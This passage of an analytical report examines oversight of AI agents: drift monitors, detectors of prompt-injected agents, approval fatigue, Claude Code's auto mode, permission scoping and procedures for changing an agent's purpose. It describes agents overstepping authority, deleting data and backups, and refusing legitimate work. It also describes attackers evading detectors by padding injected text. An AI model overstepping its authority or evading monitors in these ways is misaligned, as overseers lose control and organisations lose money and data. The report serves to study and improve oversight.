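The retailer could reset the baseline only when someone entitled to change the agent's purpose approves a change. Suppose that when the alarm goes off in week 5, the head of customer service confirms that she has let the agent refund delivery charges as well, and expects this to bring the average refund to £12. The retailer then resets the baseline to £12, and the next alarm will go off above £13.80. If the average keeps rising by 3% a week, it will reach £13.84 in week 11 and set off the alarm, because the new baseline includes only the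 rise she approved.

This works because she approved a particular level. If she instead resets the baseline to the current average whenever the alarm goes off, it will go off every five weeks. After a year, she will have approved ten small increases, and refunds will still be about 4.7 times their starting level. Vaughan found this pattern in the lead-up to the Challenger accident. The monitor should therefore also show her the original £10 with each new increase she is asked to approve.

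An approved reset also helps when an agent's purpose becomes narrower. If the decision to end goodwill credits resets the expected number of credits to zero, an agent that keeps issuing them will set off the alarm, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

Monitoring will still miss some drift. If support staff were already handing out unapproved credits when the retailer recorded the baseline, the monitor will treat those credits as normal. Ten credits to an employee's friends will barely change an average over thousands of refunds. The monitor also won't detect a change in something it doesn't measure, such as which customers get a refund.

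Monitoring will also raise false alarms when behaviour changes for legitimate reasons without anyone having made a decision. Refunds may rise before Christmas because more parcels get lost, even though the agent's purpose hasn't changed. The head of customer service then has no change of purpose to approve, but someone still has to confirm that the agent is doing its authorised job. The retailer can use a seasonal baseline for a regular event like Christmas, but not for an unexpected courier strike.

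### Comparing a finished run with the purpose

A monitor can avoid the problems of a baseline by comparing each finished run with the agent's written purpose instead of its past behaviour. Copty and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, where planted instructions are meant to divert four simulated agents, one each for office work, travel booking, banking and managing a Slack workspace. The agents ran on GPT-4o without defences. The planted instruction succeeded in 2,480 of the 10,536 usable runs. AgentDojo determines success by checking what happened to the simulated accounts and mailboxes, so these labels are more reliable than labels assigned by a model.

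The monitor, also GPT-4o, read the record of each run and scored it from 0 to 1. Copty and colleagues compared the monitors mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen drifted run scores higher than a randomly chosen run that did not drift. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%. With only the record of the run, the monitor achieved 84.3%. The agent's raw configuration raised this to 89.7%, and the intent profile raised it to 94.9%.

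They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, and it scored 90.9%. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, however, AlignmentCheck had far fewer false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that had really drifted, was 95.9%, compared with 75.9% for the monitor with the profile. The two monitors had similar recall, catching 91.2% and 93.3% of the drifted runs.

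These results are compatible because AUROC measures performance across all thresholds, and a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for both monitors. According to Copty and colleagues, the profile-based monitor performed particularly well at low false-alarm rates, so a higher threshold would probably suit it better. But a retailer that used it with a threshold of 0.5 would get many more false alarms than with AlignmentCheck.

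### When drift is rare

Precision depends on how common drift is, and about 24% of the runs in this test had drifted. An organisation whose agent drifts less often needs the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of undrifted runs that a monitor flags. Copty and colleagues don't report it, but it can be calculated from their figures. The profile-based monitor caught 93.3% of 2,480 drifted runs, or about 2,314. These made up 75.9% of the runs it flagged, so it flagged about 3,049 in total, including about 735 false alarms. With 8,056 undrifted runs, the false-alarm rate was about 9.1%. The same calculation gives about 1.2% for AlignmentCheck.

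Now suppose the retailer's agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 10 have drifted, and the two monitors perform as they did in the test:

| | Monitor with the profile | AlignmentCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted runs caught, out of 10 | about 9 | about 9 |
| False alarms among the other 9,990 runs | about 911 | about 120 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1% | about 7% |

Both monitors catch nearly all the drift, but most of their alarms are false. For half of its alarms to be real, a monitor that catches nine drifted runs could raise only nine false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. The problem is general. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of such detectors, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data. None covered what happens when attacks are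 rarer. A detector with an AUROC of 87.9% in the paper's own tests would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one if 2% of runs contained a successful attack.

The 9% and 1% rates are also uncertain for ordinary work. Of the 8,056 undrifted runs in Copty and colleagues' test, 7,959 were failed attacks, in which the agent encountered a planted instruction but did not carry it out. Only 97 were ordinary runs without an attack. The rates therefore mostly describe how often a monitor mistakes a failed attack for a successful one. Even if a monitor had raised no false alarms in the 97 ordinary runs, its true rate for such work could be as high as 3%, or about 300 false alarms in 10,000 runs.

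Abbasi and colleagues found that the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the kind of run. The detector with an AUROC of 87.9% flagged 12% of ordinary runs, 22% of failed attacks, and 39% of "hard negatives", which are legitimate runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. If the profile-based monitor follows the same pattern, it will flag less than 9% of the retailer's routine refunds but more than 9% of unusual legitimate cases. That would be a problem for adaptive oversight because a newly approved use will produce many unusual cases at first.

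Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, with Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, and got a much less favourable result. Its AUROC was 93.0%, but if 2% of runs contained a successful attack, only about 10% of its alarms would be real, compared with the roughly 61% that Copty and colleagues' figures imply. The two tests used different models and rules for raising an alarm, and Abbasi and colleagues used ordinary runs instead of failed attacks as their main comparison. An organisation therefore can't rely on a published false-alarm rate and has to measure how often the monitor flags its own agent's legitimate work.

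### Approved changes that look suspicious, and drift that looks useful

A new tool is one of the most common approved changes, and it can cause a monitor that has learned from past runs to raise many false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues simulated new tools by hiding tool names from their detectors. The detector that combined tool use with other behaviour flagged 19% of attack-free runs, including the difficult ones, when every tool was familiar, and 66% when every tool was unfamiliar. If the retailer gave its agent a new set of tools for arranging returns, such a monitor might treat much of the approved work as an attack.

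Abbasi and colleagues partly solved this problem by hiding some of the tool names during training as well. A detector that reads the sequence of tool calls then kept its false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%, however many tools were new. But it still became worse at ranking attacked runs above legitimate ones as more tools became unfamiliar. It would also help if the retailer told whoever runs the monitor about a new tool before the agent starts using it.

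Attackers can make drift look ordinary too. The detectors had learned to associate attacks with short tool outputs, because attacked runs in the training data tended to contain them. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text containing the planted instruction, the share of attacked runs that the combined detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't test whether an agent would still follow the instruction in the longer text, so the fall may exaggerate what a real attacker could achieve. The detectors had also learned other quirks of their training data. None of those trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another, whereas AlignmentCheck, which wasn't trained on either benchmark, did well on both.

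All of these tests measure how well a monitor detects an agent diverted by planted instructions. The agents' purposes didn't change during the tests, so the results don't show whether a monitor can tell an approved change from an unapproved one. AgentDojo also treats the user's request as trustworthy. If a support worker asks for a goodwill credit that the policy doesn't allow, AlignmentCheck will probably accept the credit because the agent is doing what the user asked. The profile-based monitor is more likely to catch it because the profile forbids such credits, but it will also flag approved credits unless the profile is up to date.

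Asking whether an action was useful doesn't help much to tell drift from legitimate change. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) sampled 600 runs in which agents had overstepped their authority, and used three language models to judge the first violation in each. They judged that 85% of these violations advanced the task with no sign of an error, and that another 12% advanced it but showed signs of one. The paper calls this analysis exploratory, and on the related question of why the agents had failed, the judges agreed barely more often than by chance. Still, the result fits the retailer's case. An unapproved credit calms the customer and closes the complaint just as well as an approved one, so a reviewer who checks only whether the credit helped will let it through.

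## What does strict oversight cost?

Monitoring can't show whether anyone approved a change, so an organisation may prefer to have a person approve every action before the agent takes it. Critics have a strong case against this. Work waits for approval, and cautious rules block useful actions along with harmful ones. Nobody tries new uses that might have turned out well, and some staff switch from the approved agent to tools the organisation doesn't supervise. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless actions a day may also stop reading them, which would leave the organisation with all these drawbacks and no working check.

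The evidence for these drawbacks is uneven. Researchers have measured delays and refused actions. Surveys show that many employees use unapproved tools, but they don't show that strict rules are the reason. Nobody seems to have measured the experiments that organisations never tried because of strict oversight. Much of the evidence on inattentive approvers comes from Anthropic, which sells a product meant to replace them.

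### Approval fatigue

Anthropic is the source of the often-repeated figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure appears in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and another Anthropic engineering post attributes it to the company's usage data. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports a rate of 97%.

Anthropic's explanation is approval fatigue, meaning people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through prompts they recognised and sometimes skipped the check when they were in a hurry.

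Other users switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it allows everything in the script to run.

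More checking can therefore make oversight less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires. Suppose 10 of the retailer's 1,000 credits in a day break policy. If a supervisor checks only the 50 most suspicious credits, 7 of which break policy, and catches 80% of those 7, she will stop five or six. If she has to check all 1,000 and her catch rate falls to 30%, she will stop three. These numbers are invented, and the paper's results also come from modelling, not from observing people.

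### What a high approval rate can show

An approval rate of 97% doesn't show that users are careless or that the actions they approved were safe. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. A user who refuses 3% of requests at random has the same approval rate but lets through 97% of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than commands. But a user may reject a sensible plan because she prefers another one, and she seldom has a similar reason to refuse a routine command. The rejection rates could therefore differ even if users read plans and commands equally carefully.

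A better test is to plant known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends. Anthropic reports such a test with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers caught only 6 that it missed. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

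This is the best evidence so far that approval fatigue makes people miss dangerous actions, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people at early and late prompts, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. The study also covers single sessions, not months of experience.

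People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions. They saw far fewer prompts than a busy programmer does, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal. That may have kept them alert, but differences in the tasks and the people may also explain the better result.

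### Claude Code's automatic mode

Anthropic introduced "auto mode" so that users would not have to choose between constant permission prompts and no checks. Actions that only read files run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. A language model checks most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might affect its output.

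The model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
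| Quick judgement alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The retailer's monitor has the same difficulty with goodwill credits.

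Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

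Auto mode is clearly safer for someone who would otherwise bypass every check. Anthropic accepts that it may be less safe for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, so most users will now get it unless they choose otherwise.

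### Delay and the capacity to review

The clearest example of delay comes from a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's output more than doubled, from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. The company's total volume of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

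| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into the product | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. But a revert happens only when someone notices a problem, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. The merge rate can't show whether more lenient review lets through worse code either, because it depends partly on how strict the reviewers are. So although people checked less and nothing obviously broke, these measures don't establish that much of the old review was unnecessary. He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out slower damage.

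The company avoided most of the delay by reviewing fewer changes, which was the main reason the review queue shortened. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, more than 114 hours at its peak, and more than 73 hours in 2026.

Reviewers commented on roughly 1.7 times as many changes as before (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), which is close to the growth in their number, so on these figures they did not become lazier. The typical reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Commenting on the same share of changes as before would have required about three times as many commented reviews. A rule requiring human review of every change would therefore have produced a longer queue or more silent approvals, unless the company had also found more reviewers.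 He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review.

This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so the wider pattern is less clear.

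The evidence on how much time approval prompts take is weaker. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but the most productive teams may have adopted it first. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health recalls that maintaining lists of approved commands by hand was tedious.

### Useful actions refused

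Researchers can measure refusals fairly directly by giving a strict system legitimate work and counting what it blocks. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that try to grant an agent only the permissions its current task needs. One model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another in 11%. Those tasks would fail or go back to a person. Intent profiles also blocked some legitimate requests in Copty and colleagues' tests.

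Part of this cost comes from judging an action by its wording alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command meant to clear out old build files. In one project it deletes only files that the software can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because the project's settings define what "clean" means. A checker that reads only the command must treat both cases the same way.

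A system called Caper saves a snapshot, runs each command in an isolated environment, has another model review what the command did, and restores the snapshot if that model rejects the result. It was tested on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions and allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous ones. Six existing systems each allowed harm in at least 35.3% of the dangerous ones. So some refusals result from poor information, and an organisation can reduce them without accepting more harm.

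How much a refusal disrupts work also depends on what happens next. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so Anthropic counts a false alarm as a single retry. Even so, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce at least one unnecessary block in about 10% of sessions with 25 harmless actions (1 − 0.996²⁵). At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the mode is useful. But false alarms could account for all of those blocks, so the figure alone doesn't show that the mode is useful.

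### Experiments never tried

Strict oversight can prevent useful experiments, but this loss is hard to check because an experiment that nobody runs leaves no record. The best argument for it is that small failures can be informative. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic let Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Having a manager approve every price would have prevented most of these losses, but Anthropic would have learned much less about how easily customers could exploit the agent.

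This is a reason to allow small trials, which can still have firm limits on losses. It doesn't show how many useful trials strict organisations give up. The retailer could get some idea by letting a random half of its support teams try new uses within a small budget. After six months, it could count how many of those uses management wanted to keep.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

Estimates of unapproved AI use, often called "shadow AI", vary widely. A Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees found that between a fifth and a third used AI outside their IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. The survey covered organisations with at least 1,000 workers in 12 countries (HRD, *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (Williams, 2026) reports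 that a survey by the security vendor BlackFog found a rate of 49% among 2,000 British and American employees. *Survey* (2025), a notice from the accountants' body WICPA, gives 59% for American employees and 93% for executives and senior managers. The surveys defined unapproved use differently and covered AI tools in general, which for many people means a chatbot.

These surveys don't show whether unapproved use is concentrated where the rules are tight, as it should be if strictness caused most of it. Some of their results suggest other causes. In KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), 44% of employees had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, but only 41% said there was a policy on generative AI. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, about half of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, and 33% said those tools fully met their needs.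 Many people may use their own tools because they have nothing suitable at work.

In the same survey, 57% of those using unapproved tools said their direct manager knew. Managers therefore accept much of this unapproved use, and tighter rules did not force it into hiding. Employees also avoid approved AI for reasons that have little to do with oversight. Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past month and done the work by hand. It attributes this to fear for their jobs.

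Strict rules probably push some people towards unapproved tools, since a support worker whose agent refuses half her requests has a reason to paste a customer's complaint into her own chatbot. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar teams before and after a change in the rules.

### When is blocking worth it?

A simple calculation can help an organisation decide how strict to be. As an illustration, let B be the benefit of an action if it is legitimate, L the loss if it is harmful, and p the probability that it is harmful. Allowing the action is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, and blocking it is worth zero. Blocking is therefore better when pL > (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p > B/(B + L).

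Suppose the retailer's agent wants to delete old order records, which would save staff £20 of work. If it deletes the wrong records and there is no backup, replacing them will cost £2,000. The retailer should therefore block the deletion if the chance of a mistake is above 20/2,020, or about 1%. If there is a backup and restoring it costs £60, the threshold rises to 20/80, or 25%. With a 5% chance of a mistake, allowing the deletion loses £81 on average without the backup and gains £16 with it.

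The agent is equally reliable in both cases, and only the backup differs. The strictness of oversight should therefore depend more on whether an action can be undone than on how unusual it looks. This also suggests that an organisation can often loosen its controls safely if it first makes mistakes easier to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions among the forms of oversight that go beyond a simple yes or no, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from a mistake.

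An organisation has to be sure that an action is reversible. The PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the database. Restoring a backup can't undo a leak, such as an agent emailing a customer list to a stranger, so Caper cuts off outside network access. Someone also has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone.

A refusal may be reversible too. If the agent can find another route and the block costs the retailer only £2 of delay, B is £2 and the threshold for the deletion with a backup falls from 25% to about 3%. Strict checks are therefore easier to justify when a wrong refusal is cheap to put right.

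The rule helps little when nobody knows p. A new use has no history, and even 100 harmless trials are compatible with a harm rate of about 3%, three times the threshold for the deletion without a backup. The retailer would need about 300 harmless trials to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%. A fraudster can also change p by asking for small credits if he learns that the retailer doesn't check them.

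The rule can also fail when losses accumulate across actions. Applying it a thousand times still gives the best average result if the losses are independent and simply add up, but a thousand actions may share one fault. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of misreading the refund policy, and each credit is worth £20 if it reads the policy correctly but costs £60 if it doesn't. The rule allows every credit, because 20% is below 25%. Over a thousand credits, the average gain is £4,000, but the retailer has a 20% chance of losing £60,000. Some losses also grow faster than the number of actions. Leaking one address may require an apology, while leaking 10,000 may lead to a regulator's investigation. A cap on the weekly total would limit both problems, and single-action thresholds can't replace it.

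The calculation also ignores authority, since an unapproved credit can have a positive expected value and still be drift.

### Can clear limits speed up work?

Defenders of oversight reply that firm limits can save time, because an agent that can't do serious damage doesn't need to keep asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives some support for this. The company gave Claude Code a sandbox in which the agent can run commands without asking, but can change only certain folders and contact only approved servers. In Anthropic's own use, this cut permission prompts by 84%.

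That is a large reduction, but it was reported by the company that built the feature, and the figure is for prompts rather than time or finished work. In a small experiment, Voroshilov's simulated agent also needed fewer steps when it had a clear purpose and a restricted search in addition to the final check.

Yan tested the reply more directly and got a less encouraging result. Some participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but the rules did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. The share of overreaching actions these participants blocked was also about 20 percentage points lower than among those who decided on each action separately.

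The main reason seems to be that people seldom set rules that applied without asking them. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, people had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The simulated day was also short, which left little time to make up for the effort of setting the rules. A team that used the same rules for months might save more.

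Unlike most of these rules, a sandbox sets in advance what the agent can do. The retailer's £50 limit does the same, so the agent can refund a broken £30 lamp without asking but can't refund a £90 one. If the agent is instead told to "check with a manager about unusual refunds", the manager still gets the same approval requests as before.

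## Who may change an agent's purpose, and by what procedure?

A firm limit such as the retailer's £50 cap saves managers from approving each refund, but somebody will eventually want to raise it. Adaptive oversight therefore needs a procedure for deciding on changes. Researchers have proposed procedures with much the same parts: a named owner, a numbered record of the purpose, events that start a review, a limited trial, tests against earlier failures, an approver who doesn't gain from the change, an expiry date and a way to reverse the change. Companies already use some of these parts, but there is little evidence on whether they prevent drift.

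### Who proposes and who approves

The head of customer service is the natural owner of the refund agent because she knows the work and is entitled to set refund policy. But she also gains from generous refunds, which calm her department's customers and come out of somebody else's budget. The retailer could let her propose an expansion of the agent's purpose and require the finance director to sign it too.

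*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for companies with many agents, separates the roles in a similar way. One person drafts a wider policy, and two others must sign it before it takes effect. Either of those two can narrow a policy immediately and tell people afterwards, on the grounds that refusing an action creates no new security risk. This is sensible when someone suspects fraud outside working hours. Narrowing can still do harm, since honest customers may go without refunds, so the design also tracks how such changes affect the service.

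A second approver doesn't help if each approver relies on the other to read the proposal. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) found this risk in *Keeping an Eye on AI* when they applied their framework for human oversight to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers. To reduce the risk, the retailer could ask the head of customer service to judge whether a change helps customers, and the finance director to judge whether the retailer can afford it and how people might abuse it.

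An agent should not be able to widen its own purpose. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running agents on scientific work, the agent can by default edit files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because it could otherwise change its own permission settings.

Even when there is good evidence about an agent, someone with authority must still decide how much risk to accept. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that applied two company policies to the same evidence about a trading agent. The cautious policy limited orders to $1,000 and withdrew the agent's right to trade with real money, while the more tolerant one allowed real-money orders of up to $5,000. The policies differed only in how much risk the company would accept.

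### What exactly they approve

A manager who says "fine, refund the delivery charge too" may mean this one customer or every customer from now on. Numbered versions of the intent profile make the decision clearer. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for coordinating coding agents, each approval can be used only once. It records the approver, action, target, version and scope, and it can expire. Approval of one version of a plan doesn't cover the next, and permission to act in a test system doesn't cover the live one. So if the head of customer service approves refunds of delivery charges "on lost parcels", and somebody deletes those three words before the change goes live, her approval doesn't cover the changed version.

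Software can check part of this automatically. Under the scheme in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a company registers each agent with its purpose, its owner and a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the agent's definition. The software compares hashes at the start of every task. This would expose an employee who quietly raised the credit limit in the agent's configuration, unless he could also change the registered hash. The check would miss the support team's unapproved credits, because asking an agent for a credit doesn't alter its definition.

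An agent can also change while its purpose stays the same, a problem that *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) addresses. If the retailer replaces the underlying language model, version 1 of the purpose still applies, but the evidence that the agent follows it came from the old model. Replacing the model should therefore trigger a review even if the purpose is unchanged. Memory is harder to review because it may change every day. The retailer could review only the stored notes that affect what someone is entitled to, such as a note that a user is an administrator.

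### Trials, expiry and the way back

The retailer could try refunding delivery charges in a tenth of conversations for four weeks, with a cap of £250 a week, so that it could lose at most £1,000 on those charges. But four weeks without problems would not show that the change is safe from fraud, because few fraudsters will have heard about it yet. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* accepts an agent's own record as evidence of reliability, but for security it also requires outside evidence, such as an independent audit. So the retailer should also have somebody test the new version by attacking it.

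The procedure for changing an agent's purpose should also replay earlier failures, because a new rule can bring back a problem that was already fixed. For example, if version 1 limits refunds to £50 per order and version 2 adds a £5 delivery charge, refunding a broken £48 lamp could cost £53. Version 2 then has to specify whether the limit includes delivery.

An expiry date ends the new use unless somebody decides to keep it, but it offers little protection if staff can extend it casually. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, treats a later expiry date as a policy change that the agent's owner must explicitly confirm. To increase the agent's budget, the owner must confirm with a fingerprint or face scan.

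If version 2 causes problems, the retailer would, under the AAM/5C design, publish the text of version 1 again as version 3. The new number keeps the history clear and lets software reject any permission issued under version 2. This restores the earlier rules but doesn't recover money already paid out, and an agent in the middle of a long session may keep following version 2. Baum and colleagues therefore require revisions to reach the running agent reliably, and quickly enough that the next inspection doesn't examine behaviour from before the change.

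### When to review

Organisations can review an agent's purpose or permissions at fixed intervals (periodic recertification), after particular events, or each time the agent starts a task.

| Design | What it catches | What it misses | What it demands of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic recertification | Forgotten access, and slow changes in use if the reviewer looks for them | Harm between reviews | Regular work by people who understand the agent |
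| Review triggered by events | Incidents, alarms, new tools and new models | Changes that nobody chose as a trigger | Someone available at short notice, and patience with false alarms |
| Temporary permission for one task | Access left over from earlier tasks | Repeated requests that each look legitimate | Little if software grants it, apart from correcting wrong refusals |

Recertification easily becomes a formality. SC Media, a trade publication on computer security, describes quarterly reviews in which managers certify permissions that they neither requested nor understand. An agent built for a three-month data migration may keep its database access indefinitely, because access is usually removed when a person leaves. SC Media offers no figures, but it suggests reasonable remedies, including a named sponsor for each agent, a description of the business task in every review, and access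 that ends with the project. Even a careful quarterly review can catch a problem late. If refunds start to rise by 3% a week just after one review, they will be about 47% higher by the next.

Reviews triggered by events allow a faster response, and the trigger doesn't have to come from the monitor. The retailer could also start a review when the agent's owner leaves her job, since otherwise nobody might be responsible for the agent. But nobody would recognise a support worker's first request for an unapproved credit as an event that calls for a review.

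Temporary permissions expire as soon as an agent finishes its task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* explains that this is newly practical because an agent's task arrives as text, which software can read to set permissions. Companies have given people permissions by role because nobody could adjust them for every task. Withholding credentials from an agent prevents it from misusing them, however capable it is.

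The difficulty is estimating what the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that the estimate can be too narrow or too broad. It cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases, so an agent may well use any excess permission it receives. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated request can lead to a broader permission than anyone intended, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

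This design also does not account for totals. The refund agent could receive a new permission for each of a thousand unapproved credits, and every permission would expire on time. The retailer could use temporary permission for rare, powerful actions, such as refunding a lorryload of lost parcels, but it would still need a periodic review to find the staff habit.

### Three proposals and the evidence for them

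*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) matches controls to whether an AI system keeps learning while in use and how widely its decisions have effects. A fixed system with a narrow task needs clear rules and testing. One that learns in use also needs regular checks on whether its results are still acceptable. If a system affects many others, the organisation should map how an error could spread. The refund agent's language model doesn't learn from customers, but the agent still needs regular checks on its results because its stored notes and the way staff use it can change.

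Their most useful example here is a global bank's lending process. For each use of AI, a committee recorded the risk level, the required controls, and who could approve changes to the model. The bank built these requirements into its credit-approval software so that staff could not skip them, and any exception needed signatures from both the business and risk sides. One organisation ran 100 existing client files through each new lending model and investigated where the model and the relationship managers disagreed. Lanzolla and colleagues also recommend comparing intended uses with actual decisions after launch, which is probably the step most likely to reveal the support team's habit.

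These practices are in use, but the evidence doesn't show how well they work. Lanzolla and colleagues interviewed people at seven organisations and used public documents from more than 40 other financial institutions. They did not measure whether the practices reduced errors, and people who run a company's governance have reason to describe it favourably. Their lending examples involve models that score applications, rather than agents.

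The second proposal, ARIA, is a design for banks in which many agents work together. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) treats an agent's policy as a versioned document that includes its own amendment procedure. An incident, a near miss or a deliberate test attack can lead to a proposed amendment. Staff register in advance what the amendment should achieve, test it on past or artificial cases, and check that it hasn't brought back old failures. The amendment takes effect only with evidence, the owner's approval and a plan for reversing it.

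Giving an agent more freedom requires further safeguards, including a time limit, evidence from attacks or stress tests, and independent validation if the stakes are high. A good record can support granting an agent more authority, but no agent gains it automatically. An agent can lose authority immediately after a violation.

All three researchers work at the Santander AI Lab, but they say the paper is not evidence that Santander uses ARIA. Their two simulations cover monitoring and containment but don't test the amendment procedure. To test it, they propose a field study comparing fixed policies, policies changed only in reaction to incidents, and policies changed through the full procedure. The study would measure whether amendments prevent later violations and whether the rules become too complicated or fit only the last incident.

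Baum and colleagues describe a cycle in which a person specifies an agent's purpose, the agent works within it, and the person then inspects what it did and revises the purpose. She can learn about her own commitments from the inspection. A research-group leader, for example, may see how many students her agent has turned away and only then realize that she expected student supervision to take priority. Inspection can also reveal cases that her instructions left undecided and give the students a chance to object. Some reviews happen during a session, while others follow a period of work, cover many such periods, or happen when her role changes.

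In this cycle, the same person sets the purpose, inspects the results and approves the revision. That suits a group leader with a secretary agent, but it gives a company no protection against an owner who gains from expansion. Baum and colleagues deliberately leave out cases where the person in charge is an institution. They offer a philosophical account of what good oversight requires, not a tested method. They believe current systems don't meet these requirements, and that if high-risk agents need such oversight, their deployment should wait.

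### From the week-5 alert to a decision

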